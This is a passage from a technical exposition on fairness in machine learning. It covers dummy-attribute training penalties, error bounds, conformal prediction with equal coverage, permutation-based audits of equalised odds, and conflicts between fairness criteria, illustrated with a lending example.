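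Both theorems also let the prediction depend on A, which matters more for a lender without the attribute. Suppose an attribute-blind model predicts 1 with probability p when the feature is present and q when it is absent. Its rate of positive predictions in any group is then q plus (p − q) times the share with the feature. Those shares differ between the groups at each label, so the rates match only if p = q, which means the prediction doesn't depend on the model's only input. Likewise, a lender that knows only whether applicants have an old account can satisfy equalised odds only by approving everybody with the same probability.

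Richer features give a blind randomised rule more ways to satisfy equalised odds. If applicants fall into m distinct profiles, the rule has m probabilities to set, and equalised odds for two groups and two labels imposes two linear equations on them. With four or more profiles, some non-constant rule must satisfy both equations, though it may predict poorly. With continuous features, the rule needs hardly any added randomness, since a detail such as the cents in an account balance can supply it. For yes-or-no decisions, the restriction to deterministic models therefore matters less than Tang and Zhang suggest. However, the dummy penalty is stricter than equalised odds for such decisions, because it compares the whole distribution of the model's probabilities and not just two rates.

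### Error bounds and certificates

Woodworth and Gunasekar had already proved bounds on both accuracy and unfairness for yes-or-no predictions. But Tang and Zhang point out that those bounds assume the class of models contains a fair one. Two later papers give bounds for penalties closer to the dummy method.

Sohn and colleagues prove an error bound for a version of the method that draws dummies from P(A), without regard to the label, and so trains for demographic parity. With high probability, the model that minimises the objective on the sample falls short of the best value achievable in the whole population by at most the sum of two kinds of term. Some measure how flexible the two networks are, and the others shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the training data. With enough data, minimising the objective on the sample therefore comes close to minimising it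 in the population.

The theorem doesn't cover equalised odds, and an extension would also have to account for errors in estimating how A depends on Y. It assumes that training finds the exact minimiser, which the training game may not do. It also bounds prediction error and penalty together, so a model within the bound may be accurate but unfair. A corollary similarly limits the loss of accuracy to λ times the difference in penalty between the most accurate model and the chosen one, plus sampling error. This loss can be large when the most accurate model depends strongly on the group.

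Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, offer a bound that does not depend on how training went. Their statistic, EOₖ, is for two groups and a yes-or-no label. It reweights group 1 so that both groups have group 0's mix of labels, and then compares the groups' distributions of Z, the model's internal representation of a person. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two groups' averages over a family of smooth functions of Z. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate ÊOₖ satisfies

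|ÊOₖ² − EOₖ²| ≤ 8ν · max(1/ρ₀, 1/ρ₁) · √(log(2/δ) / n) + a term for the flexibility of the model class

where ν is the largest value of the kernel that defines the family, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the groups' shares of the sample. The inequality holds for every model in the class at once, so it covers whichever model the developer ends up with, converged or not. Ni and Huo call such bounds "practical certificates of fairness compliance".

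The guarantee is less useful in practice because the bound is loose. With ν = 1/4, EOₖ can be read as a gap in average predictions between 0 and 1. For 1,000 people split 600 to 400, the first term of the bound alone is 0.30 at 95% confidence. The bound is on the square of EOₖ, so a measured value of zero is compatible with a true gap of √0.30, or 55 percentage points. With ten million people, this would still be 5.5 points.

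The statistic also adds the differences at the two labels before measuring their size, so opposite differences can cancel. Suppose 80% of group 0 repay, and a model approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, against 80% and 50% in group 1. After reweighting, the approval rate is 74% in both groups. If Z is the decision, EOₖ is zero, although the false positive rates differ by 40 points. A low value is therefore necessary for equalised odds but not sufficient, and the certificate covers a weaker property. Comparing the groups separately at each label would fix this but leave fewer people in each comparison. Ni and Huo's paper includes no experiments.

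Other recent guarantees concern different criteria. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Hoag and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer choose a limit on demographic disparity and aims to keep every later prediction within it with high confidence. This limit does not help with equalised odds.

### Prediction sets with equal coverage

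Romano and colleagues do offer one guarantee that holds for finite samples, though for another property. Instead of a single answer, the model gives each person a set C(X, A) of possible labels, such that

P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 90% for every group a.

The technique is a form of conformal prediction from *With Malice Towards None* (2019), an earlier paper by Romano, Candès and two colleagues. The developer sets aside a calibration sample that is not used in training. Each person in it gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to their true label, so a high score means a bad prediction. The developer then picks a threshold for each group. For a group with 99 people in the sample, it is the 90th smallest score. A new person's prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold for that person's group.

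The proof ranks the new person's score among those of the 99 others. If all 100 people come independently from the same distribution, the new person's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds regardless of the model's quality or how it was trained, though a bad model produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, and with 99 people the coverage for a particular sample varies around it with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

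On the medical survey data, *With Malice Towards None* found that an ordinary conformal method with one threshold for everybody covered White people less often than the target and non-White people more often. Calibrating each group separately brought both to 90%.

Separate calibration needs A at the time of use, because the threshold for a new person depends on their group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a procedure that looks up the person's group and then applies that group's threshold. A lender that does not know the applicant's group therefore cannot use the only formal guarantee in the paper by Romano and colleagues, even if the underlying model is attribute-blind. Such a lender could apply the highest group threshold to everybody. Every group would then have at least 90% coverage, but the prediction sets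 would be larger than necessary and coverage would no longer be equal.

Equal coverage also differs from equalised odds, because it conditions on the group but not on the label. In the loan example, suppose the sets contain the true label for all repayers in both groups, but for only half of the defaulters in group 0 and five sixths of those in group 1. Coverage is then 90% in each group but differs by 33 percentage points among defaulters. One reviewer of the paper by Romano and colleagues doubted that people would be satisfied with a guarantee for groups rather than individuals. However, *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) explains that a guarantee for every combination of features is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

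*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) defines coverage within every combination of several protected attributes, so each combination needs its own calibration sample. If that sample has fewer than nine people, a 90% guarantee is possible only if the prediction set contains every label. The paper therefore also develops a weaker, adaptive guarantee focused on the groups for which the model performs worst.

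## Using dummy attributes to test a finished model

No proof guarantees that the trained model satisfies equalised odds, so someone has to check it on data not used in training. Romano and colleagues propose a hypothesis test that uses dummy attributes again and applies to any model, including one trained without them. The test starts from the hypothesis that equalised odds holds and produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong against the hypothesis if it were true.

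### The procedure

1. Split the audit data at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a model r that predicts Ŷ from A and Y.
3. On the second part, use r with the real attributes to predict Ŷ, and compute the average squared error t*.
4. Replace the real attributes in the second part with fresh dummies from P(A | Y), and compute the error again with the same r. Do this K times.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of dummy errors that are no larger than t*) / (K + 1).

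If equalised odds fails, a person's group helps to predict the model's output even when the label is known, so r should predict the output more accurately with real attributes than with dummies. In the loan example, r would learn the four approval rates in the table. Its squared error is about 0.128 with the real attributes and 0.156 with dummies. If none of 999 sets of dummies gives an error as low as the real attributes do, the p-value is 1/1,000.

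In Romano and colleagues' simulation with two mirror-image groups, the p-value was 0.001 for ordinary regression and 0.452 after training with the penalty. The preprint has the inequality in step 5 backwards, which would give the worst violations the highest p-values.

Under squared error, the best r is the average prediction for each group and label, so the test responds to differences in averages and can miss other differences. Suppose a lender's model scores every repayer in group 0 at 70, but scores half the repayers in group 1 at 50 and the other half at 90. Both groups average 70, so the test has essentially no power. But a cutoff of 60 would approve all the repayers in group 0 and only half of those in group 1. An auditor could catch this by testing the decisions as well as the scores.

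For classifiers with several classes, Romano and colleagues test only the probability that the model gave to each person's true class. They found this test more powerful than one that uses all the probabilities. But it misses violations that appear only in how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

### Why the p-value is valid

The procedure is a special case of the conditional randomisation test, which Candès and three colleagues introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016). Their aim was to find which of many features, such as genetic variants, carry information about an outcome beyond what the other features provide. Translated to equalised odds, their proof is one line:

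Ã | (Ŷ, Y) ~ A | Y ~ A | (Ŷ, Y)

where ~ means "has the same distribution as". The first step holds because of how the auditor draws the dummies, and the second is equalised odds itself. If equalised odds holds, the list of real attributes is therefore just one more draw from the distribution that produced the K lists of dummies. The real error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 errors. With 999 sets of dummies, it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 lowest, so a fair model gets a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of audits.

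This argument holds however poor r or the audited model is. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Holdout Randomization Test* that even an adversary could choose r without raising the rate of false alarms. A bad r only makes real violations harder to detect. The reversed inequality in the preprint illustrates the difference, since its p-value is also valid but useless.

Tansey and colleagues made the test require less computation. The general version may require refitting a model for every set of dummies, whereas theirs fits r once and only recomputes its error for each set. The auditor must fit r on separate data. If r were fitted to the people used in the test, it would pick up chance patterns in their real attributes that the dummies don't share, and fair models would fail too often.

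The proof also assumes that the people in the audit are independent of one another and that the model was fixed before the audit. Real audit data can violate the first assumption. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates for hospital readmission between two racial groups with 43 and 31 readmitted cases, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. Treating repeat visits as separate people makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On the second assumption, Romano and colleagues used the entire dataset to tune their models, partly to pass this test, and acknowledge that some optimism remains. Selecting models for high p-values doesn't cause false alarms, but it makes a high p-value less informative.

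### The loan example

When the label has only a few values, the auditor can shuffle the real attributes among people with the same label, without knowing P(A | Y). If equalised odds holds, every way of choosing which 160 of the 640 repayers belong to group 1 is equally likely, whatever the decisions were. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this method a local permutation test and shows that it is valid.

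Of the 640 repayers, the lender approves 528. Shuffling puts 132 members of group 1 among them on average, with a standard deviation of

√(528 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 112/639) ≈ 4.2

The last factor is there because shuffling keeps the size of group 1 fixed. Independent dummy draws let that size vary, which is why the count had a standard deviation of about 10 when the dummies were first introduced.

| Applicants in the audit | Label | Expected approvals in group 1 | Standard deviation | Actual approvals | Shortfall in standard deviations |
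|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Repays | 132 | 4.2 | 96 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | Defaults | 40 | 3.3 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 100 | Repays | 13.2 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | Defaults | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With 1,000 applicants, neither shortfall is plausibly due to chance. The last two rows divide the counts by ten, which gives fractions of people. Rounded to whole numbers, 10 of 16 repayers are approved in group 1 and 43 of 48 in group 0. Shuffling produces 10 or fewer approvals in group 1 about 2.2% of the time, so this sample would still be significant at the usual 5% level. But samples vary, and a two-sided test would miss the 30-percentage-point gap among repayers in about a quarter of audits with 100 applicants. It would usually miss the 20-point gap among defaulters.

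Romano and colleagues call their dummy test the first formal test of equalised odds, though they note in their supplement that general tests of conditional independence for categorical data date from the 1950s. The dummy test is more useful for numerical labels, where shuffling within each label is not possible.

### Numerical labels

If almost everyone has a different label, protected attributes can't be shuffled among people with the same label. A common workaround is to group the labels into bins and shuffle within each bin. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, explain that this loses the guarantee, because independence at each exact value does not imply independence within a range of values. For example, a model that predicts patients' use of medical services perfectly satisfies equalised odds. But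 if group 1 has lower use than group 0 within the bin from 5 to 10 visits, the model's predictions for group 1 in that bin are lower too. With enough data, the binned test would reject this model.

No other procedure avoids this problem entirely. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that when the conditioning variable is continuous and no further assumptions are made, a test that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of cases for every distribution satisfying conditional independence also detects any given violation in at most 5% of cases. This is because any apparent link between group and prediction might arise from both depending on some extremely irregular function of the label, and no finite sample can rule this out.

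The theorem does not apply to yes-or-no labels, because the auditor can test each label separately and combine the results. It also does not apply if the auditor knows P(A | Y). The dummy test therefore replaces an impossible task with the difficult one of estimating P(A | Y) well.

### When the estimated distribution is wrong

Berrett and colleagues worked out how much a bad estimate can matter. For a test at level α, the false alarm rate satisfies

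P(p ≤ α) ≤ α + E[ d_TV(Qⁿ, Q̂ⁿ) ]

where d_TV is the total variation distance, and Qⁿ and Q̂ⁿ are the true and estimated distributions of the whole list of n attributes, given the labels. The bound assumes that the auditor made the estimate and chose the statistic without using the audited people's attributes and predictions.

Because the distance is between whole lists, small errors add up. If the lender's auditor estimates the share of group 1 among repayers as 26% instead of 25%, the distance for 640 repayers is about 0.23, and the bound on the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 28%. An estimate of 30% raises the distance to 0.84, which makes the bound almost worthless.

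Berrett and colleagues also proved that the bound is essentially tight for the least favourable statistic. How close a test comes to the bound depends on the statistic the auditor uses. Suppose a model approves 82.5% of repayers in both groups, and the auditor draws dummies with the wrong share of 30%. If the statistic is the number of approved repayers in group 1, the dummy count averages 158, while the real count is around 132. A test for shortfalls would then flag this fair model in more than 80% of audits. If the statistic is the difference in approval rates between the groups, the dummy difference still averages zero, and a two-sided test raises a false alarm in only about 6% of audits.

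The error of r behaves more like the second statistic. Under equalised odds, the best r does not depend on the attribute, so small errors in the dummies' distribution matter little. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) shows that, in a closely related test, the distortion depends on the product of the error in the estimated distribution and the fitted model's remaining dependence on the attribute. The worst-case bound is therefore too pessimistic for the test by Romano and colleagues, provided that r is well fitted.

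Berrett and colleagues show that, to estimate a distribution with k unknown parameters well, the estimation sample should be much larger than k times the test sample. In their own test on bicycle rentals, they estimated the distribution from 149,912 rides and tested 7,346. Romano and colleagues put 60% of each dataset into training and 20% into the final test, so an estimate from the training data uses only three times as many people as the test. In the loan example, that ratio would typically give an error of about one percentage point in the share of group 1 among repayers. Simulations by Berrett and colleagues were more encouraging than the theory, with false alarm rates close to 5% once the estimation sample was larger than the test sample. But these simulations used a simple correlation as the statistic and the correct type of model for the distribution. With the wrong type of model,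 false alarms increased.

Several methods reduce the risk:

- Berrett and colleagues reuse the real attribute values and shuffle them with unequal probabilities, so that likelier arrangements occur more often. In the worst case this inflates false alarms no more than fresh draws do, and in their simulations it did so much less, with slightly lower power.
- Tansey and colleagues re-estimate the distribution on many resampled versions of the data and weight each comparison pessimistically. This makes the p-values conservative, also at some cost in power.
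- *CRT* (2026) learns the distribution partly from external data. Its false alarm rate approaches the intended level if the total variation distance shrinks to zero as the samples grow.
- Shah and Peters avoid sampling altogether. Applied here, their test would predict both Ŷ and A from Y, and check whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It tolerates fairly slow improvement in both predictions as data accumulate, but detects only this kind of correlation.

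### A p-value is not the size of a violation

One reviewer of the paper by Romano and colleagues asked what a hypothesis test adds when an auditor can measure the gap between groups directly. Another wanted to see the actual violations alongside the p-values. A test helps the auditor tell a real difference from chance, since even a fair model shows some gap in a finite sample. It is also useful for numerical labels, which have no single pair of rates to compare, but the p-value does not replace a measurement of the violation.

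A high p-value does not show that a model is fair. If the lender's true gap among repayers were 5 points, an audit of 1,000 applicants would find no significant difference about 70% of the time. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) nevertheless proposes issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever its test fails to reject equality. Under that rule, a lender could improve its chances of a certificate by supplying less data.

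A low p-value does not show that a violation is large. With a million applicants, a gap of half a percentage point among repayers would be more than four standard deviations from zero. A simulation in Romano and colleagues' supplement shows the same problem at ordinary sample sizes. Two models trained without the penalty both had a p-value of 0.001, the lowest the test could return, so the p-values could not distinguish them. The typical prediction error was 0.64 higher for the minority than for the majority in one model, but only 0.17 higher in the other.

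A confidence interval gives both the size of a violation and its uncertainty. For the lender's gap of 30 points among repayers, the 95% interval is roughly 22 to 38 points with 1,000 applicants and 5 to 55 with 100. For numerical labels, kernel partial correlation can measure the violation.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance, and certifies a violation only if the lower confidence bound on the gap is above that tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender's lower bound would be about 23 points for 1,000 applicants, which certifies a violation. For 100 applicants it would be about 9 points, which is evidence of a gap but not of an unacceptable one. To certify that a model is acceptable, the upper end of the interval must be below the tolerance. Even if the measured gap among 640 repayers were zero, the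 interval would extend about 7 points either side of zero.

Numerical settings can also change a verdict when the gap is near the threshold. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models under different settings, such as reduced precision, and checked whether gaps stayed on the same side of a 5-point threshold. The verdict changed in six of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the threshold, and in none of the 43 cases where it did not.

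### How much data an audit needs

The size of the smallest group usually determines whether an audit can detect anything. For demographic parity, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) defines the required sample size per group and finds that it grows with the inverse square of the error the auditor will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many people. Equalised odds requires a larger sample, because the relevant number is how many people in the smallest group have a given label.

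Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure that shuffles group membership among patients with the same outcome. They used synthetic data for 16 diseases, so the results are about the audit, not any real population. In their power simulation, an audit had a 9% chance of detecting a 5-point gap with 500 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. The median group in their benchmark had 308 patients.

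Roy and colleagues' results show why an auditor should report group sizes alongside gaps and p-values. The average gap was 27 points for race and 19 points for food security, yet the race gap was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases and the food security gap for all 16. The smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the disease, while the smallest food security group had 123. For age, the average gap of 11 points was not significant for any disease, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues conclude that a non-significant gap like this is not evidence of fairness.

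Some groups are too small for a test to detect any violation. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that if a model rejects 90% of the population, rejecting every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. This again concerns demographic parity. Testing for equalised odds would split the group by label, leaving fewer people in each comparison.

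More queries and larger auditing networks help this kind of audit more than access to a model's internal layers does. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found this when they trained auditing networks to estimate the demographic parity gaps of 1,650 small classifiers.

### Audits without the protected attribute

Many organisations have predictions and labels but no record of the protected attribute. An auditor could infer the attribute from other information, but *Beyond Internal Data* warns that this often introduces bias and raises legal concerns.

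Another option is to combine datasets. A bank might know its applicants' savings, occupations and loan outcomes, while a census gives the distribution of race within each occupation. *Beyond Internal Data* joins such sources through the variable they share and creates synthetic people with all of these attributes. Its simplest method draws each person's race from the distribution for their occupation, regardless of their savings or loan outcome.

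The synthetic race is a kind of dummy attribute because it is independent of everything else once the occupation is known. If group 1 has less savings than group 0 within the same occupation, the synthetic data will not contain that difference. An audit of the synthetic data would then miss any violation that the model causes by using savings, however large the synthetic sample.

In experiments with three benchmark datasets, fairness measures on the synthetic data came close to those on the real data. However, the shared variables favoured this result. For income data, one of them was family relationship, which often reveals a person's sex because its categories include "husband" and "wife". A second, more cautious paper with the same main title computes every joint distribution that the separate datasets allow, which gives the auditor a range of possible gaps instead of a single figure.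 If the range includes both zero and an unacceptable gap, only data with both the attribute and the outcome for the same people can show whether the gap is acceptable.

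## What happens when the attribute is correlated with the outcome

In the loan example, 80% of group 0 repay but 40% of group 1 do, so the protected attribute and the label are correlated. The dummy method does not treat this correlation as a violation of equalised odds, because dummy attributes drawn from P(A | Y) have the same correlation with the label.

A perfect predictor therefore incurs no penalty. It approves 160 repayers and no defaulters in group 1, and the expected counts are the same with the dummies. The covariance between approval and membership of group 1 is −0.096 with both the real attribute and the dummies, so the covariance term is also zero.

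Dummies drawn from the overall group shares would not have this property. Each applicant would have a 40% chance of getting the value 1, so dummy group 1 would contain 256 repayers and 144 defaulters instead of 160 and 240. Unless the developer corrected the dummies with weights, this mismatch would make the total variation distance between real and dummy triples at least 0.192 for every model, including the perfect one.

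### How a strong correlation can hide a gap

Preserving the correlation has a drawback, which is easiest to derive for two groups and yes-or-no decisions. Among people with label y, let p be group 1's share, and let r₁ and r₀ be the two groups' approval rates. The approval rate for everybody with that label is r = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. Approved members of group 1 with label y make up a share P(y)·p·r₁ of the population with the real attributes, and P(y)·p·r with the dummies. The difference is

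P(y) · p · (r₁ − r) = P(y) · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

The other three combinations of group and decision at the same label differ by the same amount, up or down. The total variation distance is half the sum of all these differences, ignoring their signs:

distance = 2 · Σ_y P(y) · p(1 − p) · |r₁ − r₀|

where p, r₁ and r₀ take their values at each label y. In the loan example, repayers contribute 2 × 0.64 × 0.1875 × 0.30 = 0.072 and defaulters contribute 0.032, which gives the distance of 0.104.

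The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the two groups are equally common among people with the label. It approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, even if the gap in approval rates stays the same. The table shows the effect for 640 repayers, of whom the lender approves 82.5% overall. The third and fourth columns assume that the approval rate is 30 percentage points lower in group 1. The last two columns give the size of a gap relative to the chance variation in an audit that shuffles the attribute among repayers.

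| Group 1's share of repayers | p(1 − p) | Approvals missing in group 1 | Contribution to the distance | 30-point gap, in standard deviations | 10-point gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 48 | 0.096 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 36 | 0.072 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 17 | 0.035 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 4 | 0.008 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

When group 1's share falls from 25% to 2%, the same gap contributes about a tenth as much to the distance. An audit of this size would detect a 10-point gap roughly 80% of the time at a share of 25%, but only about 15% of the time at a share of 2%. To detect it roughly 80% of the time at the 2% share, the audit would need nearly ten times as many repayers.

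The training penalty fades in a similar way. For small gaps, the Jensen–Shannon divergence that an ideal discriminator measures is approximately

J ≈ ⅛ · Σ_y P(y) · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)² / [r(1 − r)]

The covariance term shrinks faster because it squares a difference proportional to p(1 − p). If the whole violation is among repayers, this term becomes about 90 times smaller when p falls from 25% to 2%.

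A developer can raise λ to compensate, but λ applies to all labels at once. Suppose group 1 makes up 2% of repayers and half of defaulters. Per person, a given gap among defaulters then adds almost 13 times as much to the distance as the same gap among repayers, so the penalty pushes training much harder to close the gap among defaulters. However, correcting decisions about a few people reduces overall accuracy only slightly, which partly offsets the weaker penalty if the model can identify those people from the features.

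These figures are calculations for an idealised population, not experimental results. For the test, they agree with a theorem by Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*. They analysed a version of the conditional randomisation test for cases where the attribute shifts a numerical prediction by a small amount, h/√n. In large samples, its power is that of a test on a normal variable with variance 1 and mean

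h · s / √(σ² + E²)

Here σ² is the noise in the predictions, E² is the error in estimating how they depend on the label, and s² is the average variance of the attribute among people with the same label. For an attribute with two values, s² is the average of p(1 − p) over labels. In the loan example, s² is 0.20, compared with 0.24 if group and repayment were independent, so the correlation reduces the test's power only slightly.

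The COMPAS data on reoffending give a similar result. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants, with recorded reoffending rates of 51% and 39%. These rates give an s² of 0.236, compared with 0.240 if the two rates were equal, so differences in base rates of this size barely weaken the method. It weakens seriously only when the label almost determines the group or when a group is small to begin with.

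Small groups are the more common problem. A group that makes up 2% of people at every label gives the same factor of 0.0196, even though the attribute is uncorrelated with the label. In the synthetic clinical benchmark by Roy and colleagues, 54 of the 78 groups had fewer than 500 patients in the test data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

A penalty on the difference r₁ − r₀ itself would not weaken. But with a share of 2%, it would depend on the decisions for about 13 repayers in group 1, so chance could account for much of the difference it penalised.

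### When the label determines the attribute

At the extreme, the label determines the group. Suppose every applicant in group 0 repaid and every applicant in group 1 defaulted. Every repayer then gets the dummy value 0 and every defaulter gets 1, so each dummy equals the real attribute. The real and dummy triples are identical for any model, so the penalty has nothing to correct. In the hypothesis test, the error with each set of dummies equals the error with the real attributes, so the p-value is 1.

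Equalised odds does hold here, but only because no two groups share a label, so there is nobody to compare.

This becomes a problem if later applicants break the pattern. A model might judge applicants by the language they speak at home and be perfectly accurate on the training data, because language reveals the group. It would then refuse the first members of group 1 who would have repaid. Neither training nor an audit on the old data could have exposed this. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, exclude such cases by assuming that every combination of group and label that may occur in use also occurs in training. Without this assumption, they explain, the data cannot show how a model will behave on the missing combinations.

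With a numerical label, the problem can affect only part of the range. If all the patients with more than 50 medical visits a year are in group 0, the predictions for them add nothing to the penalty. An auditor can't see this from the p-value for the whole dataset, and so should also report how many people each group has in different parts of the range.

### Conflicts with other fairness criteria

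When base rates differ between groups, a model that satisfies equalised odds generally has to violate other common fairness criteria. If the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, the group with the larger share of repayers will have a higher overall approval rate, which violates demographic parity.

| Group | Approved | Repay, among the approved | Would have repaid, among the refused |
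|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 408 of 600 (68%) | 384 of 408 (94%) | 96 of 192 (50%) |
| 1 | 176 of 400 (44%) | 128 of 176 (73%) | 32 of 224 (14%) |

The approval rates differ by 24 percentage points, which violates demographic parity. Under equalised odds, this difference always equals

(difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

or 0.4 × 0.6 in the example. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* concludes from this that both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often. In the second case, its decisions are useless. The paper's own mortgage example has base rates of 33% and 10%, and its model meets both criteria by selecting 30% of everybody, whether or not they would repay.

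Allowing small violations helps only a little. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model violates each criterion by at most ε, the product above is at most 2ε. If ε is 5 percentage points, the lender's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most 25 points in either group.

This conflict matters in practice because some official tests resemble demographic parity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 44 to 68, or 65%, so an employer with these selection rates would fail. The Dutch human rights institute's framework for assessing discrimination tests whether profiling selects groups in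 proportion to their numbers. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility* shows that this amounts to demographic parity.

The table also violates predictive parity, which requires that the approved applicants in each group be equally likely to repay. Chouldechova derived an identity that links this probability, the positive predictive value (PPV), to the base rate b and the error rates:

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · TPR

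where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except when no approved applicant defaults. To raise group 1's PPV to 94% while still approving 80% of its repayers, the lender would have to cut that group's false positive rate from 20% to about 3%.

Chouldechova used the identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. At cutoffs of 4 or higher, the tool came close to predictive parity between Black and White defendants, and its developer cited this to defend it. Critics pointed to its unequal error rates. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, equal predictive values and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for White defendants.

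Which criterion matters more depends on the consequences of a decision. Chouldechova considered a hypothetical sentencing policy that gives every high-risk defendant a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentence lengths. If the long sentence is 12 months longer than the short one, a gap of 20 percentage points adds an average of 2.4 months for the worse-off group. Equalised odds would remove this difference, but predictive parity would not.

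Models that output probabilities face a similar conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered calibration within groups together with a weaker form of equalised odds. The weaker form requires only that repayers have the same average score m₁ in both groups, and that defaulters have the same average score m₀. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate b, so

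b = b · m₁ + (1 − b) · m₀

Subtracting this equation for one group from the same equation for the other gives

b₀ − b₁ = (b₀ − b₁) · (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

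If repayers score 0.8 on average and defaulters score 0.2, the average score would be 0.68 in group 0, where 80% repay, and 0.44 in group 1, where 40% do. The same score would generally mean a different chance of repayment in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this gives a decision-maker a reason to treat people with equal scores differently. A lender that doesn't know the group cannot do so, but it will still have more defaults among the people it approves in group 1.

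*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if base rates differ between groups, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and a version of calibration called sufficiency. It also proves that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness in every respect. Even if base rates are equal and a model meets every criterion on the list, it will fail some other criterion as long as the groups' features have different distributions.

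The dummy method does not resolve these conflicts. The dummies preserve the difference in base rates, so the target distribution for training violates demographic parity and, unless predictions are perfect, sufficiency. Using the penalty therefore means prioritising equalised odds over these two criteria.

### Changes in base rates after training

If base rates change between training and use, a model that satisfies equalised odds will continue to do so as long as P(X | A, Y), the distribution of features in each group at each label, stays the same. The rates that equalised odds compares depend only on the model and this distribution, so they don't change when repayment becomes more or less common in either group.

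Approval rates and predictive values, however, depend on the base rate. If the share of repayers in group 1 rose from 40% to 60%, a lender that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters would approve 56% of the group instead of 44%, and 86% of those approved would repay instead of 73%. A model tuned to demographic parity or predictive parity could therefore stop satisfying it without being changed.

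Makar and D'Amour show that equalised odds can also protect accuracy. They write the average loss as

R = Σ_y P(y) · [ P(A = 0 | y) · R₀(y) + P(A = 1 | y) · R₁(y) ]

where R₀(y) and R₁(y) are the groups' average losses at label y. Under equalised odds these two losses are equal, so changing the groups' shares at a label has no effect on the total. P(y) has to stay the same, because repayers and defaulters may have different average losses.

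Suppose group 1's share of repayers rises from 25% to 50% and nothing else changes. The lender's original model was right about 828 of 1,000 applicants, but is now right about only 780 because it approves repayers in group 1 less often. A model with the same overall rates that satisfies equalised odds stays at 828. However, if group 1's share had fallen instead, the original model would have become more accurate, and the equalised-odds model would have missed that gain.

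Fading makes such a change more dangerous. If group 1 makes up 2% of repayers during training, a 30-point gap hardly affects the penalty. If the group's share later rises to 50% and the gap stays the same, the approval rate among all repayers falls by 14 points.

The assumption that P(X | A, Y) is stable is most plausible when the label causes the features. In Makar and D'Amour's example, pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray, and the number of men with pneumonia can change without changing what pneumonia looks like in men. In lending, the features usually cause the label, because income and savings affect repayment. In a recession, people with moderate savings may start to default. Defaulters then have more savings on average than before, so the distribution of features among defaulters has changed and the guarantee no longer applies.

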